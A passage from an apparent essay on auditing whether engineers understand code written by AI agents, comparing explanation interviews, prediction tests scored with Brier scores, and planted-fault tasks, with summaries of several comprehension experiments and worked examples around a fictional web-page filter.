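This team passes, with a recommendation to analyze errors more rigorously and keep better track of open problems. Bodkin and colleagues agree that the engineer's argument was wrong, because a normal score with a new seed on another machine doesn't make the result valid. They call this an error of scientific judgment. Their audits would fail people who can't explain what they built or don't understand their own analysis, but not people who make errors of judgment that they can recognize and reason about. This distinction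 is meant to keep a failing grade a clear sign of lost understanding, rather than of haste or poor planning, and to give staff less reason to hide their mistakes.

### Whether the line holds

The distinction is easy to apply when someone understands a risk and takes it anyway. If the engineer had said he knew the second run couldn't rule out a bug but released the report because of the deadline, he would have fully understood the risk but used bad judgment.

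But he said something different, and he seems to have believed that the second run made the reported numbers safe. It couldn't, because he had changed the seed and the machine together, and one might expect a normal score whichever of his three causes was right. On this reading, he misunderstood what his own test could show, which looks like a failure to understand the analysis. His argument looks like one of the meaningfully incorrect answers for which he would fail under the rubric.

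There is still a case for passing him. He knew that the problem was unresolved, admitted it when the auditor asked, and named the first place to look if it came back. The lead in the other audit, by contrast, was confidently wrong about his own code. Analysis is also one of the areas where Bodkin and colleagues ask for familiarity rather than deep understanding. But if the pass depends on that lower standard, it doesn't show that auditors can separate understanding from judgment.

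The auditor might have settled whether the engineer understood his test by also asking what result from the second run would have pointed to a bug. If the engineer had replied that no result could have done so reliably, because he changed two things at once, the auditor would know that he saw the flaw. If he had insisted that a normal score ruled out a bug in the data loader, the auditor would know that he didn't understand the test. The example ends before this, with the engineer admitting that he can't justify his choice, which could come from someone who sees the error or from someone who has run out of answers. The distinction is worth making, but auditors will need to keep asking questions until they can tell which is true.

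### What happens when people try to explain

Psychologists have good evidence that people often discover the limits of their understanding only when they try to explain something. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the method. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after explaining than before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, movie plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

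Other researchers have since found the illusion in children and experts, and about subjects from household devices to public policies. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics. An experienced engineer may therefore sincerely say she understands a change and be wrong.

AI may make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know things they could easily look up with a search engine or an AI. If so, an engineer who always has an agent at hand might mistake its knowledge for her own. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes another possible confusion, between knowing how to operate a device and knowing how its parts produce its behavior. This could explain how a team might describe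 its program's purpose fluently but be wrong about what the program does with an unfinished experiment.

These findings support asking for explanations instead of self-ratings, but a drop in someone's confidence doesn't necessarily show an auditor where the gaps in their knowledge are. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments with 240, 327 and 264 participants. In the first, people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one and then rated all six again. Across the experiments, trying to explain one thing led people to report knowing less about others too. After attempting to explain a zipper, for example, they thought they knew less about how snow forms. An engineer who loses confidence halfway through an audit may be doubting everything, including the parts she knows well, so the auditor has to grade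 what she says about each part.

It is less clear whether explaining changes what people do later. Bodkin and colleagues hope that expecting an audit will make staff try harder to understand their work. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and were less biased toward trusting automation. That effect came from expecting to answer for a decision. The act of explaining may do less. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered failures to replicate a well-known finding that explaining how policies work makes people's political views less extreme.

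### Explanation tests for programmers

Programming teachers test students' understanding by having them explain code. In an "explain in plain English" question, a student reads a short piece of code and says what it does. A good answer gives the code's overall purpose, such as finding the largest number in a list, while a weaker one describes each line in turn. "Questions about learners' code" are about programs the students themselves submitted. A teacher might ask why a loop stops when it does, or what a variable contains at a certain point. These questions are closer to a comprehension audit, because they test whether the person who handed in a working program understands it.

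Researchers use similar questions to measure how well people understand code. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) describes four methods, of which the most popular is asking people for information about the program. The others are asking for an opinion, such as a better name for a function, asking people to rate their own confidence, and having them edit the code, for example to correct a defect. The popularity of questions doesn't prove that they work, and an auditor needs to know whether people who explain a program well can also maintain it.

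A recent experiment is relevant here, although it used explanation mainly for teaching. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, gave 78 novice programmers up to 90 minutes to build a web application in which students choose their courses. A third worked by hand, a third used an AI model freely, and the rest used the same model but had to pass an "Explanation Gate" before adding the model's code to their program. To pass, they had to explain the code's logic and how it handled state updates, meaning changes to the information that the application keeps. A second AI model graded each explanation from 1 to 5, and participants who scored below 3 got guiding questions and another attempt.

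The grading scale separates reciting from understanding, much as a human auditor might. A participant who said only that clicking a button adds the course to the list would score 1, and one who named the function that sends the course to the database would score 2. To score 3, participants had to connect cause and effect, for instance by explaining that the application waits for the database to confirm the choice so that the screen and the database agree. For higher scores, they had to discuss what happens when something goes wrong. Sankaranarayanan reports that 62% of rejected answers only repeated the request to the AI or the names in the code. The basis for this figure is unclear, because the software kept the length and score of each answer but not its text.

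After the building phase, Sankaranarayanan switched off the AI and put a fault into everyone's program. The application no longer waited for the database, so a course could appear on the screen and vanish when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to repair it. Of the 26 who had used AI freely, 20 failed (77%). In the gate group, 10 of 26 failed (38%, which the paper rounds up to 39%), as did 8 of the 26 who had worked by hand (31%). The gate group had taken longer to build their programs, averaging 65 minutes compared with 48 for those who used AI freely.

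The experiment suggests that novices learn more about AI-written code when they have to explain it. The benefit may be overstated, because the gate's questions repeatedly covered state updates, which is where the fault was. Of the gate participants who repaired the fault, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. Questions about something else might have helped less. Voluntary questions may help too. The six people who used AI freely and repaired the fault had asked the model for an average of 4.2 explanations each, compared with 0.4 among those who failed.

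The result is less encouraging about using explanations as an exam. The gate group had to give passing explanations to get the AI's code into their programs, but 10 of the 26 still couldn't repair a fault in what they had been asked about. If an auditor had used the gate to decide who could maintain the program, those 10 would have passed without the understanding the task required. An audit interview should be harder to pass. Participants at the gate got guidance after each rejection and needed 2.4 attempts on average, and at least one appears to have gamed it, whereas a human auditor could have followed up on weak answers. But the experiment didn't measure how much difference that would make, and novices working for two hours on one task may be a poor guide to professionals who maintain a system for years.

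### Fluent and hesitant speakers

A common objection to interviews is that they reward people who speak well. An engineer with shallow knowledge may pass by sounding confident, while a colleague who knows the system thoroughly may fail because they freeze or struggle for words in a second language.

Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to make allowances for anxiety, disability and limited fluency, and to give people enough time to answer. When auditors restate an answer, the contributor can correct a misunderstanding before it affects the grade. The ban on disciplinary action should make the meeting less frightening. Colleagues can answer too, so the team can still pass if one person has a bad day.

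Some of these safeguards could interfere with other parts of the procedure. Auditors may consider how much effort an answer required, but an engineer may pause for a long time because she is translating. Also, if an auditor restates a vague reply more clearly and the engineer simply agrees, he may end up grading his own explanation. He could avoid this by writing down her words first and then asking her what his version leaves out.

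Bodkin and colleagues don't say whether the rule against AI-generated answers would let an engineer use AI software to translate her answers or turn her typing into speech. A laboratory should settle this before the meeting, since such software might improve an answer as well as convey it. The laboratory could provide a human interpreter, or let people write an answer on the spot or draw a diagram.

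These measures mainly prevent auditors from failing people who do understand the system. The best safeguard against passing fluent speakers who know too little is to ask them to show where in the code something happens, the request that exposed the gap in the fictional fine-tuning program. This request also suits hesitant speakers, who can point to the right line and say very little.

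## The case for testing predictions of the system's behavior

In the fictional audit of the fine-tuning program, the team failed because its lead wrongly predicted what the program would do with an unfinished experiment. A prediction test consists entirely of such predictions. The auditor presents a case, the engineer writes down what she expects the system to do, and they compare her answer with what it does.

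People who favor these tests argue that someone who understands a system can say what it will do before it does it. The auditor checks each prediction against what the system does, so an engineer's nerves or eloquence don't affect the result. In their rubric, Bodkin and colleagues similarly ask contributors to explain "expected behavior including edge cases", but contributors don't record predictions and auditors don't score them.

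### Simulatability

The idea comes from interpretability research, which studies how people can understand AI models. Researchers in this field call a model "simulatable" if a person can work out what it will do. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) defines the term strictly, requiring that a person could take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. A looser definition, which is more useful for audits, requires only that the person predict the output correctly.

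*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two tests of whether a person can predict a model's behavior. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and an explanation of the model, then predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what change to the input would produce a different one.

For the invoice program, a forward question would be what a business pays for an order of 900 euros before tax. A counterfactual question might be how large a business order of 500 euros (600 with tax) would have to be to earn the discount. An engineer who knows that the program compares the threshold with the price before tax would answer 1,000 euros, while one who thinks it uses the price after tax would answer about 833.

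In forward simulation, the right answer is whatever the model outputs, even if that output is a mistake. An engineer who knows only what a program should do will therefore predict well until she reaches a case that the program gets wrong.

### Experiments on predicting models

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with undergraduates to see whether software-generated explanations help people predict a model's behavior. One model classified excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative. The other judged from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers excluded three of their 32 students and tested ten a second time, which gave them 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

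In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a model's decisions and predicted its decisions on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case and the model's decision, then predicted its decision on an altered version. Supplying the altered version is easier with many people than asking each of them to invent one.

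The movie model was right about 81% of the time and the income model about 83%. If Hase and Bansal had drawn cases at random, a student who always predicted the correct answer would have scored just as well without knowing anything about the models. They used equal numbers of correct and incorrect decisions in the forward test so that this strategy would score only 50%.

Without explanations, the students averaged 63% accuracy on movie reviews and 71% on incomes. Only two of the five explanation methods clearly helped. LIME, which lists the details that pushed a decision each way and how strongly, raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points. The other, which compares a case with a similar example, raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by about 10 points. The experiment may have been too small to detect effects from the other three.

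Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more correct predictions. This fits the psychological research on explanation, in which people's sense of understanding was a poor guide to what they knew.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports similar tests on language models that explain their own answers. People and AI judges saw a yes-or-no question and a model's answer to it, then predicted the model's answer to an altered question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. For example, if the original question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the altered one might be about a sports car.

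The explanations helped both people and AI judges, but the size of the gain depended on how the researchers had altered the questions and how capable the judge was. A weaker AI judge gained about 30 percentage points, while a stronger one, which already predicted fairly well without explanations, gained about 15. Hong and Roth also looked for anchoring, in which a judge repeats the model's original answer. A judge that did this would score well if most alterations left the answer unchanged, so Hase and Bansal had made the decision change in about half of their cases.

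*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which also uses counterfactual simulation, links such tests to knowing when a model is likely to be right and what its limitations are. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a good score may not show this knowledge. In that study, language models took the place of people and predicted how other models would sort texts, such as biographies by occupation. Some predictors saw only a description of the task and the names of the categories, and none of the model's decisions, yet they scored above 70% on several datasets.

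The model had gotten half of the cases wrong, so always giving the correct answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, a predictor had to match at least 40% of the model's errors. Poché and colleagues conclude that the predictors were mostly solving the task themselves, and recommend including more cases that the model gets wrong.

The experiment didn't test whether people do the same, but an experienced engineer and a coding agent may well share some assumptions. She might predict the agent's program correctly without having read it, because she would have written it the same way, mistakes included. An auditor could check for this by giving the same cases to a comparable engineer who has never seen the program. If the first engineer does no better than the second, her score is little evidence that she knows this particular system.

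These researchers all used predictions to grade explanations. They averaged results over many cases and participants, and didn't try to decide whether a particular person understood a system well enough to be responsible for it. No published study appears to have used prediction tests to audit the people responsible for AI-built systems. Anyone designing such an audit would have to borrow from these experiments and from the methods forecasters use to score predictions.

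### A test on a document filter

Suppose an AI laboratory collects web pages to train a language model and has an agent write a filter that decides which pages to keep. The agent's documentation says the filter removes spam, very short pages and damaged files, and keeps articles and technical writing. The code differs slightly from this description. It discards pages with fewer than 200 words, pages where more than 30% of the lines repeat earlier ones, and pages where more than 15% of the characters are digits or symbols. It keeps any file it can't read.

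The auditor starts by collecting cases. Some are a random sample of pages the filter recently processed, which test whether the engineer knows how the filter normally behaves. Others are edge cases, such as pages of 195 and 205 words, or failures, such as a damaged file. The auditor also looks for pages where the agent's documentation suggests the wrong answer. For example, a programming tutorial is technical writing, but it may contain so many brackets and numbers that the filter discards it. An engineer who has read only the documentation will expect the filter to keep it.

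The auditor first runs the filter on these pages privately, to see how many it keeps and to choose a balanced set. The engineer then states, for each page, the probability that the filter keeps it, without help and without running the filter. She sees no results until she has finished, because she could use earlier answers to work out later ones. She and the auditor then run the filter together, so that she can see the results are genuine and object to any ambiguous case. For a system whose output varies from run to run, the auditor would repeat each case several times.

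Probabilities are more informative than yes-or-no answers because they distinguish mistaken beliefs from doubt. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) handles doubt by counting a case as "unsimulatable" if a person can't infer the output, whereas Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every case so that nobody could do well by answering only the easy ones. With probabilities, an engineer can answer every case and still admit that she has no idea by saying 50%.

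### Scoring the predictions

Suppose the filter keeps 80% of pages in everyday use. An engineer who always answers "keep" will be right about 80% of randomly drawn pages without knowing anything about the code. The auditor can prevent this by choosing equal numbers of kept and discarded pages, or can account for it by comparing the engineer's score with the 80% base rate.

The auditor can compare the engineer's predictions with the filter's decisions using the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. For each page, the auditor records 1 if the filter kept it and 0 if it didn't, subtracts the engineer's probability that the filter would keep it, and squares the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares. A perfect score is 0, and lower scores are better.

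Someone who says 80% for every page is off by 0.2 on the pages the filter keeps and by 0.8 on those it discards, so their score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If an engineer scores 0.12 on the same pages, her skill is 1 − 0.12/0.16 = 0.25, which means her error is a quarter smaller than that of someone who knows only the base rate.

On a balanced set, someone who knows only the base rate predicts 50% every time and scores 0.25. A score of 0.12 would then be a skill of 0.52. Because skill depends on the mix of cases, the auditor has to report the mix along with the score. The Brier score also discourages people from overstating their confidence. An engineer who is 70% sure of an answer can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, but a worse score of 0.30 if she claims to be certain.

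Here is how an engineer might do on six balanced cases.

| Page | The documentation suggests | The filter's decision | Her probability of "keep" | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article of 800 words | keep | keep | 90% | 0.01 |
| News item of 150 words | discard | discard | 10% | 0.01 |
| Programming tutorial full of code | keep | discard | 90% | 0.81 |
| Well-written advertisement of 600 words | discard | keep | 30% | 0.49 |
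| Long song lyrics, 40% repeated lines | nothing clear | discard | 20% | 0.04 |
| Damaged file | discard | keep | 40% | 0.36 |

Her Brier score is 0.29, slightly worse than if she had said 50% every time. She was wrong on exactly the three pages where the documentation is misleading, which suggests she relied on it instead of the code. Her mistake about the tutorial worsened her score the most because she was confident about it. It may also be the most harmful mistake in practice, since the laboratory could be throwing away programming material it wants its model to learn from.

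Six cases are too few to base a grade on. With 20 balanced cases, someone who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right and about a 6% chance of getting 14 or more. An auditor might therefore require at least 15 correct answers before treating guessing as an unlikely explanation. At two minutes a case, the test would take 40 of the 90 minutes that Bodkin and colleagues suggest for a meeting.

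This threshold is crude. An engineer who is right 75% of the time in the long run would miss it in nearly four tests out of ten, while one who is right 90% of the time would almost always reach it. Reaching it shows only that an engineer probably wasn't guessing. The auditor still has to decide how accurate the engineer should be, given what the filter is for and how well an outsider does on the same cases.

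The auditor could also ask the engineer to edit the tutorial so that the filter would keep it, which is a counterfactual question of the kind Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. The engineer would have to know to cut the code samples, which is much harder to guess than a yes-or-no answer.

A laboratory could also collect predictions during ordinary work. If an engineer wrote down her predictions before she approved the filter, they would be evidence of what she knew at the time, provided she made them herself.

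### What prediction tests can miss

An engineer's score depends heavily on which cases the auditor chooses. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read short Java programs with or without AI, then answered questions unaided, including some about what the code would do when it ran. Scores were close to the maximum in both conditions, so the quiz had limited power to show whether AI had helped. If an auditor chose cases this easy, almost every engineer would pass, but using only the filter's strangest decisions could cause even its best engineer to fail.

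Auditors can reduce this problem by deciding in advance how many cases to include from each group (ordinary pages, edge cases, failures and pages with misleading documentation), drawing cases at random within each group, and reporting a separate score for each. But a score on a deliberately difficult set still doesn't show how often the engineer would be right in her daily work.

Another difficulty is that people can understand a program that is too complicated to run in their heads. Lipton points out that a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a small neural network. If the filter had 300 rules, an engineer might know what each one did and still lose track of how they combined on a particular page.

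Letting the person being tested read the code during the test would help, although the test would then partly measure reading speed. White and colleagues left the code visible but allowed at most three minutes for four questions, so that students couldn't put off reading it until the quiz.

Learned models are even harder to predict. Suppose the laboratory replaces the filter's rules with a neural network that has learned from examples which pages to keep. The engineers who trained it may know everything about the training and still be unable to predict what it will do with a particular page. Bodkin and colleagues exempt contributors from explaining this kind of behavior.

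If an engineer says 60% for every page and is right 60% of the time, she scores 0.24, barely better than someone who always says 50%. That may be the best anybody could do, in which case her score reflects how unpredictable the network is. The auditor could compare her with other experts, or ask her about the ordinary code around the network, for example what happens to a page when the network returns no score.

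People can also predict a system's behavior well because they are familiar with it, even if they don't know how it works. An engineer who has looked at the filter's output for six months may know that it removes programming tutorials, but not that it does so by counting symbols. She would predict correctly that a tutorial will be removed, but might be wrong about a page of sports results, which the same rule removes. Testing her on unfamiliar pages can therefore show whether she knows the rule or has only noticed a pattern.

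But even an engineer who predicts every decision correctly may not know why the agent set the limit at 15%, or whether anybody meant to lose the tutorials. She may also be unable to change the rule without causing a new problem. To test this, an auditor has to give her a change to make or a fault to find.

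## The case for setting practical tasks without AI help

Engineers need to understand a system mainly so that they can work on it. Some people therefore think the best test of an engineer's understanding is a practical task that requires it, done without AI help. The auditor might plant errors in a copy of the code and ask the engineer to find them, describe a failure and ask for its cause, or request a change that doesn't break anything else. Examiners test nuclear reactor operators in a similar way, by simulating emergencies.

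A practical task directly tests whether someone can repair a program, whereas an explanation or a prediction is only indirect evidence that they can. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, 10 of the 26 novices who had to pass the Explanation Gate couldn't repair their programs.

### Finding faults in AI-written code

The experiment by Oertel and colleagues comes closest to such a test. Its 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers, and each was given three short Java exercises, including the invoice calculator. They wrote one program by hand, produced another by chatting with a language model, and only read the task description for the third. In this crossover design, every participant works under every condition, so the researchers can compare people with themselves. The researchers also varied which exercise went with which condition.

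Participants thought the study was about code quality and efficiency, so they had no reason to study their code for a test. They had to correct their programs until the code passed the researchers' checks. An experimenter then planted four faults in each of the two programs, and five in a finished solution to the third exercise, which the participant had never seen. A fault might be a number that was off by one, a reversed condition or a plus sign in place of a minus. Participants had to find the faults without AI or any other outside help.

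| Code | Faults found | Average time spent searching | Modelled time per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Produced with a language model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

The last column comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the exercise, the order of the tasks, and people's experience and skill. After these adjustments, a fault took 1.3 times as long to find in AI-written code as in handwritten code, and 2.7 times as long in unseen code. People who prompted the model, judged its answers and fitted its code into a program therefore learned a good deal about the code. Their advantage over working with unseen code was about 60% as large as the advantage from writing by hand when measured by the share of faults found, and about 83% as large when measured by time. These percentages are approximate,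 partly because the unseen code contained an extra fault.

The gap between handwritten and AI-written code is less certain. Participants needed an estimated 22% less time per fault in their handwritten code, but the data are compatible with anything from 1% to 38%. Out of four faults, the average number found differed by only about a third of a fault. An auditor who gave one engineer a test this short couldn't tell from her result whether she or a model had written the program.

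The test also partly measured recall. Participants said they found 59% of the faults in their handwritten code, and 34% of those in their AI-written code, because they remembered the original. Someone can remember that a line had a plus sign without knowing why it was there.

Using the model saved participants about ten minutes of programming but added about 30 seconds to their search for faults. For a program this small, that trade is worthwhile unless one of the faults they missed was important.

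### Experiments with other tests

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what people learn about an unfamiliar tool. They recruited 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers, who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two exercises with Trio. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

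According to Anthropic, where the research took place, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The difference given in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, perhaps because the group without AI had more practice at it. The median participant in that group ran into three errors during the exercises, compared with one in the AI group.

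Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
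| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

These groups are tiny, and the people who asked good questions may have been better programmers anyway. But the average scores in the first and last rows are 47 percentage points apart, even though both groups had the assistant write their code. An auditor who saw only the finished programs would have little reason to tell the two groups apart.

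In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group had an agent that edited their code directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so the students had to write most of the program themselves. Everyone then answered questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions.

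The agent group did much worse than the chatbot group on some questions. When the researchers showed students two pieces of code that did the same thing and asked which was theirs, the agent group was right 59% of the time and the chatbot group 96%. On questions about what a piece of code was for, the scores were 63% and 86%. But when students had to predict how the page would behave if a line changed, the groups scored almost the same, 74% and 75%. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that students can learn how a page behaves from working with an agent even if they don't learn the code.

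The students also had 20 minutes to add features to their programs with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well, because the agent group started with more complete programs but understood them less. A change task can therefore mislead an auditor who compares people working on different programs, because good code is easier to extend.

In another experiment, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an existing web application of about 3,800 lines. The students added one feature without AI and then a similar one with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They passed an average of 4.2 of 13 automated tests without Copilot and 7.2 with it. Their scores on a quiz about the application were 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot and scored 5 out of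 15 on the quiz.

The students always used Copilot second, when they already knew the application better, which should have raised their second quiz score. The experiment can't show whether Copilot kept that score down or the students had learned little in the first half hour.

In a 21-participant experiment summarized by Oertel and colleagues, Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. But they identified a group of "AI-steered" developers who performed well only while they had AI, and who struggled to show that they understood the code or to apply what they had learned to other situations.

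### Why the results differ

The three experiments that found no clear difference were also the smallest. Qiao and colleagues had 15 participants, Alakmeh and colleagues had 21, and White and colleagues had 20 students, who took an easy quiz on short Java programs. With so few people, researchers can easily miss a moderate effect, so these results are weak evidence that AI doesn't harm comprehension.

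The researchers also asked about different things. Balepur and colleagues asked about code that students would otherwise have written themselves, which is the code AI is most likely to make people know less about. Their question about which snippet belonged to whom especially favored students who had typed the code. Qiao and colleagues asked mostly about the existing application, which no student had written in either condition. Shen and Tamkin asked about a library, so their quiz measured transferable skill more than knowledge of one program.

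Someone can also understand how a piece of work proceeded without understanding the result. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a method for studying programmers and coding agents that scores these two kinds of understanding separately. An engineer who remembers every instruction she gave an agent might score well on understanding the process and badly on understanding the result.

In nearly every experiment, results varied with how people used the AI. Oertel and colleagues found that people who kept more of the model's code, or copied more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each fault. In the experiment by Qiao and colleagues, students took a quiz after using Copilot. The higher-scoring half had gone back to look at the code after writing some of it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the other half. The researchers didn't assign these habits,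 so it's unclear how much the habits affected understanding. The average result for people with AI can depend on how many of them happened to work carefully.

Experience doesn't seem to remove the problem. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the group without AI had a higher average score at every level of experience. Balepur and colleagues found that students with better web development skills understood their code better in both groups. But among students who used the agent, skill didn't predict how good the first version of the program was, so an auditor who looked only at that version couldn't have picked out the skilled students.

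Program size probably matters most for audits, but the experiments provide the least evidence about it. A person can reread a single Java method in a couple of minutes and learn much of what they missed while producing it. Three of Oertel's participants saw little or no difference between their two programs but expected to see a difference in larger work.

Most participants in these experiments were students, and even the professionals worked on exercises that lasted less than an hour. Participants also took the tests soon afterwards and used AI models much weaker than the agents AI laboratories use today. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so people have fewer chances to learn by correcting its code, although its code may also be easier to follow. Nobody has yet run a similar experiment on engineers who have directed agents for months on a large system, so the size of the gap for them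 is unknown.

### Self-ratings

If people knew how well they understood their code, an auditor could ask them. Before the search for faults, Oertel and colleagues asked 33 participants to rate how well they understood their handwritten and AI-written code. Eighteen gave both the same rating, 12 rated the handwritten code higher, and 3 rated the AI-written code higher. Each extra point on the five-point scale predicted about 20% less time per fault.

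Balepur and colleagues similarly found that students who had used the agent rated their understanding lower, and across both groups the ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in comprehension scores. The ratings predicted comprehension better than research on the illusion of explanatory depth might suggest. The participants were judging a small, specific program they had just finished, and they had nothing to lose by admitting that they didn't understand it.

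People seem to be worse at judging how much effort it takes to work with AI. White and colleagues measured students' mental effort by having them press a button whenever a small motor on their shoulder or arm vibrated, since people react more slowly when their minds are busy. When the students used AI, their reaction times rose by 11.2%, but they didn't rate the work as more demanding.

Self-ratings could help an auditor decide where to look. They are too coarse to use as a grade, since 17 of the 33 participants gave their AI-written code the highest rating, and the group missed a fifth of the faults in that code. Unlike these participants, engineers whose release depends on an audit would also have a reason to rate themselves highly.

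### Turning the experiments into an audit

An auditor could adapt these methods to the document filter from the previous section, the agent-written program that decides which web pages a laboratory keeps for training. The auditor makes a copy of the filter and the code around it, plants faults in the copy, and gives the engineer responsible an hour to find them. Faults like these would test different things:

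| Planted fault | What she needs to find it |
|---|---|
| The check for repeated lines skips the last line of each page | Careful reading |
| The filter discards pages with fewer than 20 words; the limit used to be 200 | Knowledge of the intended limit, which the documentation doesn't give |
| An earlier step joins all the lines of a page into one, so the filter never finds a repeated line | Knowledge of how the two steps fit together |

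Most of the faults in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues were like the one in the first row. In a larger system, the faults in the other rows are more informative, because every line can look reasonable while the system does the wrong thing.

The copy must not include the code's history, or the engineer could find every fault by comparing it with an earlier version. She also shouldn't know how many faults there are. The auditor has to count false alarms, since someone who marks every line will find every fault. In the experiment, about 13% of the marks people made in code they hadn't seen before were wrong, compared with 2% to 3% in the programs they had produced.

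For a diagnosis task, the auditor plants one fault and describes only its effect, for example that the filter has started to keep far more spam. The engineer has to find the cause, and the auditor records how long she takes and where she looks first. For a change task, the auditor might ask her to make the filter keep programming tutorials while still removing pages of meaningless symbols. The auditor then runs the new version on pages of both kinds that the engineer hasn't seen, and on ordinary pages to check that nothing else has changed.

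The time limit affects what the test measures. Given a week, a good engineer could learn the filter from scratch, so her result would be little evidence of what she knew when she approved it. Given only ten minutes, she may fail because she reads slowly. The auditor could try the task on a few other engineers first and choose a limit that gives them time to read the relevant code once.

Someone also has to monitor the participants, because telling them not to use AI may not stop them. In two of the pilot studies for their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that participants used AI despite being told not to: 35% in one study and about 25% in the other, which had stricter warnings. They then moved to a recruitment platform that let them record participants' screens, and confirmed that the participants there had followed the rule.

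### Comparing contributors with outsiders

Suppose the engineer finds seven of ten planted faults. The auditor can't tell from this whether she knows the filter, because a strong programmer might find seven in any program. Participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues found two-thirds of the faults in code they had never seen, so the average participant would have passed a test with a 60% pass mark. General skill also made a large difference. Participants took 37% less time per fault for each extra point they gave their own coding skill on a five-point scale, which is more than the 22% difference between handwritten and AI-written code.

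As with predictions, the auditor can deal with this by giving the same task, documentation, faults and time limit to equally skilled outsiders who have never seen the filter. Any large difference between their results and hers then probably comes from what she knows about this system.

For example, if outsiders of similar skill find six faults on average, the engineer who found seven has shown little knowledge of the filter. A less skilled colleague might find only six when outsiders at her level average three. Her score is lower, but it is much better evidence that she knows the filter.

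Matching people for skill is the difficult part. Years of experience are a poor guide. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people with more professional experience were slightly slower after adjusting for rated skill. Balepur and colleagues gave everyone a short quiz on web programming beforehand, and Shen and Tamkin used a warm-up exercise. An auditor could first ask everyone to find faults in an unrelated program, then choose the outsiders whose results were closest to the engineer's. The auditor would need more than one outsider because individuals vary a lot.

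Oertel and colleagues avoided the problem by using each participant as their own comparison. An auditor could do the same by testing the engineer on the filter and on a similar program that she has never seen. Her skill is the same in both tests, but one program may be harder, so a few other people who know neither program would have to try both. These people could be employees from different teams, which would help a laboratory that doesn't want to show its code to strangers.

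A small difference between the engineer and the outsiders doesn't always signal a problem. If outsiders find nine of the ten faults within an hour, the filter is easy to learn, and the laboratory could give it to any of them if something went wrong. The laboratory should worry more if the engineer and the outsiders all find only two. The auditor should therefore report both the engineer's own score, which indicates whether she can do the job, and the difference, which indicates whether she already knew the system.

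### Whether it makes sense to take the AI away

An engineer at an AI laboratory has agents available all day. If she can repair any fault in ten minutes with their help, testing her without them may seem pointless. Such a test could fail people who do their jobs well and reward those who memorize details nobody needs.

The objection is right about much of an engineer's work. Eleven of the people Oertel and colleagues interviewed were more comfortable giving a language model tasks that were simple, unimportant or easy to check. If an agent writes a script that draws a chart, and anyone can see whether the chart is right, it hardly matters whether the engineer could have fixed the script herself. She also doesn't need to remember the exact form of a command. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because people can correct mistakes in syntax with a quick search.

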